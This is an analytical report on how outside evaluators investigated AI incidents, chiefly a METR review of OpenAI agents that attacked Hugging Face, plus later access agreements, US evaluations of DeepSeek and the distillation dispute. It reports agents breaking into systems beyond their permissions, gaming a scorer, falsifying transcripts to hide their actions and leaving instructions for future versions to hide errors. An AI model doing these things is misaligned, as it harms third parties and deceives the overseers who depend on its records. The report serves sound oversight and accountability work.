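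OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the evidence came from 7 July or later. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that day. The investigators had no mandate to check whether this was the first time. They had better support for the end date, because the agents' records and Hugging Face's account both indicated that the agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July.

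But OpenAI had said publicly that its agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigation covered neither. A state facing a chemical weapons challenge inspection can't shrink the area its accuser requested, but no similar rule limited OpenAI's choice of dates.

### What the investigators could see

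The team originally had two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. In its first private report, the team questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited it back for 5 and 6 August. In its second report, the team noted that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then supplied a broader set and invited the team back for 15 and 16 August. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

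The extra days let the investigators correct a mistake. They had taken "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, to mean a stage of a project. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent. If they had published after two days, they would probably have misdescribed how the agents organised themselves.

The evaluators also tested whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Other evaluators could use the same method when they depend on the accused for records. Its obvious weakness here is that OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

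About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could not use the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it ruled out the re-runs in METR's proposal.

The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for data, and OpenAI provided more several times. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming.

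Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Nobody could read them all in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, with some serious mistakes. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

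A third described a malicious act by one of the attacking agents without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested the first account might have been too harsh, because the attacker had got approval from its fellow agents. Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

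The team still thought the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI. This gave OpenAI another kind of control, because it decided how much they could use the model. In practice OpenAI was generous, raising their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million and switching off safety filters that had been blocking the analysis. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

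### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and main terms of the work, but it could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model.

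The investigators' statement about redactions, at the top of the report, protects readers reasonably well against hidden cuts but less well against milder influence. OpenAI commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed its structure, emphasis and tone. They acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgements during editing. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher if METR had not needed OpenAI's cooperation again.

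In the same weeks, METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for a separate project, the test of OpenAI's monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI also said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Because the terms differed, the same organisations could tell readers about missing evidence in one investigation but not in the other.

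### What they found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents on the board had received tasks that they could not complete in the intended way, a problem that the test's designers estimate affects 30% to 40% of the target programs. The agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

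The agents had clear instructions to use only the intended method, and discussed at length how to get around them. Many also tried to hide what they had done, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, though the investigators could have missed more skilful ones.

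These findings are substantial, and some are uncomfortable for OpenAI. They also show why the excluded questions mattered. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents cooperated so readily because OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents in certain cases. The investigators could report this suggestion but had no mandate to investigate it.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that METR had agreed to investigate the break-ins by Claude models. The agreement avoided several of the limits at OpenAI. METR had eight weeks at first instead of two days, and it could look for a pattern in transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

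By then, Anthropic had withdrawn its first explanation, that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, from noze, reports that the company now sees both biased reasoning and recklessness in the incidents, where recklessness means a tendency to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm.

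If METR had investigated in July with a mandate limited to the question "why did Claude think it was in a simulation?", it would have started from Anthropic's mistake. A developer may write a misleading question in good faith because it doesn't yet understand the incident. Investigators therefore need the right to change their questions as they learn more, even when they trust the company.

Preparing material for METR led Anthropic to discover the fourth incident, so the agreement had an effect before METR reached any conclusions. A company that expects outsiders to check its records has a reason to check them more carefully itself. This benefit would be smaller if the company could limit the outsiders to records it had already searched.

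### The three dismissed researchers

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk for information that isn't in the transcripts. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside evaluator, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. They were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

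Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. It gave him no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

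Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to several of OpenAI's oversight groups, published on 8 October, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

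OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies, and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still committed to embedding outside assessors. It did not describe the breach because it generally keeps employment matters private, according to the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

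Some of the evidence fits OpenAI's account. Its staff had been criticising it in public without losing their jobs. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not connect the dismissals to the METR investigation. But an outsider can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and Korbak says it never gave him the details he would need to answer the charge.

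Evaluators have a problem in either case. OpenAI employees whom METR asks to interview will know that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact, and will have read his explanation. Some will be afraid and say less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this fear with a written rule on what staff may tell evaluators. Employees who followed the rule could cite it if challenged, and OpenAI could show exactly how anyone else had broken it.

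### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators and give them access like an employee's. In October, METR published a proposal to use such access for an "alignment assessment", a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave and how bad the plausible outcomes could be. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That access would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

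OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Besides Apollo Research and METR, they were Transluce, a research laboratory that also tests models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The agreements differ considerably:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Time and access | Main limit |
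|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; relevant code, training data, results of training runs and checkpoints | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of what agents did in training and tests, and monitoring records | One training run in the first phase |
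| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; selected models, tests and results | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own software | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

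Apollo's agreement is the most informative about how a dispute might go. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that models do not show such behaviour in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are worth checking because OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions telling its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

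OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or to protect security or intellectual property, but not because it might make the company look bad. It can ask for redactions on similar grounds, including redactions of evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo may suggest employees to interview and may explain how redactions affect what readers can judge. Apollo will publish two reports that state their limitations and list the questions it could not assess.

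Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI's monitors were off for a week in March. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest formally that this is true, or it can look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines and the records are unavailable, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions about internal use. Readers would then know that something was missing, though not what, which is much better than Apollo saying nothing, particularly if OpenAI declined several times on the same subject. But a refusal doesn't confirm the accusation, because OpenAI may have innocent reasons to refuse, such as not knowing whether the engineer is right.

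METR can set its own priorities within the one training run it is assessing, change its searches as it learns more, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment's scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed. An accusation about another model, or about what managers did with METR's warnings, would fall outside it. The two sides have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have yet to settle its scope.

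None of the four agreements matches Altman's pledge. Zvi points out that the assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that none is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That check would be the most useful one for anyone with an accusation. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. All three dismissed researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to after Altman's promise.

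OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says it has to balance access against security and confidentiality while the field has no standard rules. Apollo has also called its pilot a first step towards broader access. These are reasonable arguments for starting small, but they would be more persuasive if OpenAI had said when it expects to provide the access that Altman promised.

Goodfire's role is less clearly an investigation. It will help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour, which Zvi compares to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but a company that OpenAI might still want to buy would be a poor choice to investigate a serious charge against OpenAI.

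### What outsiders gained and what OpenAI gained

One can read the August investigation as a success for limited access. Only OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, so without its consent the public would have had to rely on OpenAI's account and on what Hugging Face could see. The investigators learned how many agents took part and what they were trying to do, and published findings that OpenAI had no commercial reason to want. OpenAI also drew on their work in its own report. The investigation took only four weeks from agreement to publication.

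OpenAI also relaxed the limits, tripling the number of days after the investigators pointed out gaps in its data. If METR had insisted on a full investigation before starting, it might have got nothing.

Others think the investigation lent credibility to a company that had chosen the questions. Mother Jones objects to the six days and the reliance on AI analysis, and argues that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI decides much of what evaluators can examine. OpenAI did benefit from the report, which its spokesman cited in response to California's lawsuit. The investigators had not examined the state's charge that OpenAI misled the public about its testing, but people who heard only the spokesman could easily have thought they had.

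Both readings are partly right, and the balance depends on the accusation. The August investigation could help with some charges against OpenAI and not others:

| Possible accusation | Could the investigation test it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI understated how many agents joined the attack | Yes, fairly well | The team had most of the agents' transcripts and could compare them with the message board |
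| The agents hid what they were doing | Partly | The team found falsified entries but could have missed better ones |
| OpenAI ignored warnings in May | No | The agreed period began on 26 June |
| The agents used the same message board to attack other organisations | No | The agreement excluded other targets |
| OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate | No | The agreement excluded them |
| OpenAI's planned fixes will not work | No | The agreement excluded them, and the team could not re-run the main model |

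Limited access was much better than none for investigating the first two accusations. Readers should be about as suspicious of OpenAI on the other four as they were before the report. The facts can still help an accuser indirectly. For example, a state attorney general who knows that 700 agents took part can ask OpenAI what its monitors recorded at the time.

The August investigation is weaker evidence that relying on the developer's consent will work when misconduct is concealed. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could not avoid questions about it and had something to gain from a credible account. Company X would have much less to gain by inviting evaluators to look for a pathogen model that nobody could prove existed.

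An evaluator that accepts limited terms can at least make them hard to overlook. Wijk and colleagues listed several excluded subjects in the second paragraph of their report and gave the full terms later. OpenAI's November announcement disclosed that METR's new scope was narrower than METR had proposed, but only in a footnote.

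## What happens when a technical body handles political or competitive accusations

OpenAI could limit METR's investigation in August because it held the evidence. A government or a competitor can influence an evaluator in other ways. It can decide whose models the evaluator tests, announce the results in its own words, or stop the evaluator from publishing. People who think evaluators should only measure fear that investigating accusations will attract this kind of pressure, and that the public will then distrust the evaluator's ordinary tests too. The American centre's reports on Chinese models, the dispute over distillation and the investigations of chemical attacks in Syria each show that part of this fear is justified.

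### The first report on DeepSeek

President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed the US centre to evaluate leading Chinese models. On 30 September 2025 the centre published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the American models as OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The benchmarks included public ones and private ones that the centre had built with universities and federal agencies.

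| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model | American models were ahead on these tasks | How long the lead would last |
| One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance on 13 benchmarks | DeepSeek's low prices did not always mean low costs | Costs for someone who runs the model on their own computers |
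| Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task | Anyone using the model as an agent needs extra protection | Whether weak safeguards are typical of open models or of Chinese ones |
| With a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models | The model's own refusals are easy to defeat | The same question |
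| DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | The models reflect Chinese censorship | Whether American models repeat misleading American narratives |

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented these results almost as if they were accusations, though none of them is. He said that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

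Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report a political hit piece. He builds models with few built-in refusals, so he has an interest in the matter, but his main point is sound. The centre did not report finding a backdoor or any sign that DeepSeek's models spy on people. DeepSeek's app sends users' prompts to servers in China, but a copy of the model running on someone's own computer doesn't have to send anything anywhere. Hartford thinks the report blurred the two and left readers worried about spying when the evidence concerned weak safeguards.

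Some of his other complaints are weaker. He says the centre left out other open models (models that anyone can download), but it included gpt-oss, which is one. A single open American model is still too few for a strong comparison. He also says the centre alleged, without explaining its method, that DeepSeek costs more per token. NIST's claim was about the total cost of reaching similar performance, which can be higher for a model with cheaper tokens if it needs many more of them.

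An evaluation can have flaws in method, which make a result wrong or uncheckable, or flaws in presentation, which lead readers to a conclusion that the result doesn't support. The missing test for American narratives is a flaw in method, because "four times as many" is informative about bias in general only if evaluators test for both kinds of narrative. The private benchmarks are a compromise, since outsiders can't repeat them but developers can't train their models on the answers. Lutnick's statement is a flaw in presentation. An agent that a stranger can hijack is a security problem for its users, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek or the Chinese government meant any harm.

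The way the centre presented its findings probably damaged it more than its method did. A Chinese official or a sceptical European could dismiss the 94% figure because of who announced it, even if the figure is right.

### The V4 Pro evaluation

The centre did better in April 2026 when it tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains that the centre committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those where DeepSeek did badly. The centre also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science benchmark to check that it was running the model correctly. The announcement of 1 May quoted no politician, and it included a result that was awkward for the American side. V4 cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

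The headline was that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. To calculate this, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations, in which models are the students and tasks are the questions. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The centre estimated model ability and test difficulty from the scores of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five subject areas. It put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 scored about 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 about 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. V4's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

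V4's lag varied by subject. It beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks the centre ran, three in mathematics and one in science. It did much worse on abstract reasoning (46% against 63%), a private software test (44% against 60%) and cyber tasks (32% against 46%), where the centre had estimated V4's score from a subset of the tasks. DeepSeek may have prepared V4 for well-known public tests, or the centre's choice of subjects may have happened to suit American models. Someone who cares mainly about mathematics would put the lag at much less than eight months.

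The centre compared its estimate with DeepSeek's published scores, which it interpreted as putting V4 level with American models about two months old. But ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reports that DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 "3 to 6 months behind" the leading models. The two sides disagreed by two to five months, and the centre's comparison made DeepSeek's claims look more boastful than they were.

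Readers also interpreted the same graph differently. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) summarised it as showing a gap that widens over time, while the centre described a lead of roughly eight months. Both can be right, because an eight-month lead represents more progress when progress speeds up.

The centre's choice of whom to report on remained a problem even after its methods improved. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with AI developers, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its most prominent public reports, however, were about Chinese models. One of them, on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, included what NIST called a "CCP alignment score". Someone who read only the published reports would learn a lot about the faults of Chinese models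 but little about those of American ones, and could get the wrong overall impression even if every report were accurate.

### Political control of the centre

In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented Trump's executive order on AI security. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story, attributes this to people familiar with the matter and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials. They also had the centre take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

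That spring, the White House had also removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason.

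Despite the halt on publishing, the centre released its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was fairly balanced. It called the model probably the most capable open model at its release and found it potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open models, though its safeguards still allowed help with developing cyberattacks. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models or applied the instruction unevenly. By November the halt was apparently complete, and NIST still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment as the centre's latest news.

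Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". In his letter (Office of Senator Budd (2026)), he wrote that open findings help other researchers, and he praised the centre for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and warning businesses about DeepSeek's security flaws. Both arguments are reasonable, but the second would do little to support publication if the centre found a serious flaw in an American model, which is the kind of finding a government is most tempted to withhold.

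Politicians can also ignore a technical body. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier and Fall was briefed, but the evaluations had little influence on the decision. The outcome depended on a contest between the president's advisers and several business leaders.

The case shows that limiting an evaluator to measurement doesn't protect it from politics. The centre ran tests and investigated no accusation against DeepSeek or anyone else, yet politicians still chose many of its subjects, interpreted its results and restricted its publications. Such an evaluator needs a secure right to publish whatever it finds, and a government can take that right away from its own institute much more easily than from a nonprofit funded by donations.

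### The distillation dispute

AI developers have accused competitors of distillation, and governments have taken up the accusation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fake accounts to copy abilities from Claude. Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory* lists more than 16 million conversations from more than 24,000 accounts. The average is about 670 conversations per account, which a busy programmer could reach in several months, so the totals alone don't prove distillation. Better evidence would be that thousands of accounts shared a payment source, asked systematically related questions or were active around the clock. Anthropic holds the records that would show this.

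On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, which named six Chinese companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies described a grey market of resellers who hide where requests come from, pools of premium accounts that share the work, and systems that move traffic between providers. They also said that by mid-2026 Z.ai had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its models to reason step by step. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

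China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July, the commerce ministry had accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models. Chen and Li (2026) complained in a report for the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, that the advisory provided no evidence.

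That complaint is exaggerated but partly right. The agencies described the methods and listed warning signs that a company can use to look for distillers among its own customers. They apparently did not publish the account records that would let an outsider trace a particular request to a particular Chinese company. A reader has to trust the agencies or Anthropic, and both have something to gain. On the day of the advisory, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

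DeepSeek's own disclosure doesn't settle the matter either. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it did not intentionally include OpenAI's synthetic data in one late phase of its model's basic training. That statement doesn't cover other phases or other companies' models. DeepSeek added that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. If so, a Chinese model could come to resemble an American one even if its developer never queried the American model, so a similar writing style would be poor evidence of distillation.

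The countercharge may describe different conduct from the original accusation. The advisory accuses the Chinese companies of evading restrictions and breaking the American developers' terms of use. DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, so an American company that distilled V4 would probably break no rule. An investigator could find that both countries' companies distil each other's models but that only one side broke an agreement.

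### What a neutral evaluator would need

Nobody has publicly reported an independent check of these charges against both sides' records. An evaluator with full access to both could proceed roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic would provide the suspicious accounts' prompts, answers, payment details and network addresses.
2. The evaluator would draw a random sample of Claude's answers to those accounts, and a second sample of answers to ordinary customers.
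3. The accused company would let the evaluator search its training data, on its own premises, along with dated records of which data went into which model.
4. The evaluator would compare how often answers from each sample appeared in the training data.
5. If the suspicious answers turned up far more often, the evaluator would use purchase records and interviews to find out how the company had obtained them.

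The second sample matters because some of Claude's answers end up on the web. If the search found, say, 30% of the suspicious answers and 0.1% of the ordinary ones, it would be hard to believe that the company had collected the suspicious ones by accident. If it found 0.1% of each, web crawling could explain the matches.

Either side could reasonably object. The first step exposes customers' conversations, and Anthropic did not show customer data even to METR's embedded staff. The third exposes the training data, which may be the accused company's most valuable secret. DeepSeek is very unlikely to show it to the US centre, whose duties include assessing adversaries' systems, and it might not trust a Californian nonprofit much more. A multinational team that both companies had approved would have a better chance of getting access.

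With access only to Anthropic's records, an evaluator could confirm that someone had used disguised accounts to query Claude on an industrial scale. It could not confirm that DeepSeek had trained a model on the answers, or rule out that DeepSeek had bought them from a reseller who lied about their origin.

If the accused company releases its models openly, an evaluator could also test them for distillation without the company's consent. Anthropic could add rare but harmless phrases to its answers to suspicious accounts, and give the evaluator a sealed list of them beforehand, along with an equal number of phrases it had never used. When the accused Chinese company released its next model, the evaluator would check which phrases the model could complete. If it completed 40 of 200 planted phrases and two of 200 unused ones, Claude's answers had almost certainly reached its training data. The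 test would not show who had put them there. If the model failed to complete the phrases, that would prove little, since the accused company could have reworded the answers before training.

The dispute could also make ordinary evaluations less reliable. The agencies advise American developers to send suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them, and to alter the answers they give confirmed distillers. An evaluator that runs thousands of automated tests day and night looks much like a distiller. If a developer mistook an evaluator for a distiller, the evaluator would test a weakened model and might report that the real one was safe. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and third-party evaluators when a model changes, but a developer can only tell the evaluators it knows about, and some of the most useful tests are run without the developer's knowledge.

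Mistrust may also have reached allies. Chen and Li relay a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give its latest model to the British institute for testing before release, and that some in the British government saw this as a sign of American protectionism. Their newspaper has an obvious interest in repeating the story, but if the report is right, evaluators have already lost access because of a rivalry they had no part in.

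### Who used chemical weapons in Syria

Chemical weapons inspectors have much longer experience with hostile governments, and they tried to protect themselves by separating facts from attribution. In 2014 the OPCW set up a mission to establish whether anyone had used toxic chemicals in Syria's civil war, but its mandate did not allow it to say who had used them.

Other bodies identified the attackers. In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN-OPCW mechanism to identify those behind attacks that the mission had confirmed. The mechanism eventually attributed four attacks to the Syrian government and two to Islamic State. On 24 October 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate. Two days later the mechanism reported that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. In November Russia vetoed two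 more attempts to extend the mandate, and the mechanism ended.

No OPCW member has a veto. In June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia and others objected that only the Security Council could grant that power. A new attribution team took up cases that the mechanism had not resolved, but Syria refused to let the team into the country.

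Separating fact-finding from attribution protected the work. When the joint mechanism lapsed, the fact-finding mission continued because its mandate came from another body and did not depend on a Russian vote. The attribution team could later use the mission's evidence. If one team had done both jobs under the Security Council's authority, the vetoes of 2017 would have stopped the fact-finding too.

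It gave the inspectors themselves much less protection. In May 2014 a bomb hit one of the mission's vehicles and gunmen briefly held some of its members. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked beside its headquarters. At the time the organisation had no power to blame anyone for an attack in Syria, so those who feared its findings evidently thought the facts alone could harm them.

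An attack in Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018 killed dozens of people, and inspectors reached the site two weeks later. In March 2019 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Their report did not name a culprit, but it included outside experts' calculations that the damage around two gas cylinders found at the site was consistent with a fall from the air. Only the Syrian government and its allies flew aircraft over Douma, so any reader could infer who was responsible.

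Two months later someone leaked an assessment by an OPCW engineer, Ian Henderson, who thought it more likely that people had placed the cylinders by hand, which would suggest that the rebels had staged the attack. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, said that Henderson's document pointed towards attribution, which was outside the mission's mandate, so he had set it aside for the new attribution team. But the mission's published report contained calculations about the same cylinders. The rule was meant to keep inspectors out of politics, but applying it this way gave critics a plausible reason to say that the organisation was suppressing dissent.

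Another former inspector complained that colleagues had removed important caveats from an interim report. Russia took up both men's criticisms at a meeting of Security Council members in January 2020. The following month an OPCW inquiry found that the two had breached confidentiality, and Arias said that they had lacked much of the evidence when they formed their views. In January 2023 the attribution team examined and rejected the theory that the attack was staged. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 identified people.

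The final conclusion seems to rest on strong evidence, but it came almost five years after the attack, and by then the quarrel had harmed the organisation's reputation. The OPCW might have avoided some of that harm by publishing Henderson's calculations in 2019 with its reasons for disagreeing with them. Evaluators of AI systems could adopt that practice with little effort. If one member of a team thinks that company X's missing computing time is a bookkeeping error and the others don't, readers should learn of the disagreement from the report rather than from a leak.

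Attribution also gave other governments someone to penalise, which a finding that chlorine had been used could not do on its own. In April 2021, after the team had blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, which they had never done to any state.

### A technical team that answers to Congress

One way to protect the American centre is to write its role into law. According to Transformer, a bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would do this and raise the centre's funding to about $20 million a year. An administration would then find it harder to abolish the centre, but officials could still hold back its reports unless the law also required the centre to publish them by a certain date.

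The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, wants an evaluator outside the executive branch. It is worried about "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to favour a particular person or organisation whenever it can. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that the executive branch evaluates AI models while also buying them, licensing exports of AI chips and enforcing competition law against developers. Four developers signed Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each in 2025. A president could pressure a developer to make a model loyal to him, or the developer could guess that he wanted this and do it unasked. The agencies that might detect the loyalty all work for the president.

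Congress would therefore set up a technical team in the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies on its behalf, or in a new body. In another version of the proposal, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. The team would have a legal right to test the models the government uses, and would report to Congress and, where possible, the public. It would need deep access to those models. In one experiment that FAI cites, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams of auditors to find it. The teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed.

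FAI overstates the problem a little when it writes that every institution able to evaluate leading models belongs to the executive branch, since METR and Apollo have had considerable access. But neither has a legal right to that access, and they mostly examine risks that interest developers.

Congress is political too. It stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after a change of majority, and could do the same to a successor. The Government Accountability Office is better protected, partly because its head serves a single 15-year term. But most of its work comes from congressional committees, so a committee chairman could ask it to investigate a developer he dislikes and ignore one in his own state. Letting the minority party request an equal number of investigations would help. The proposal also covers only hidden goals in models, so the team would need a wider mandate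 to examine a concealed incident or an accusation of distillation. Foreign developers would regard the team as just as American as the present centre.

### The UN panel and the channel between Washington and Beijing

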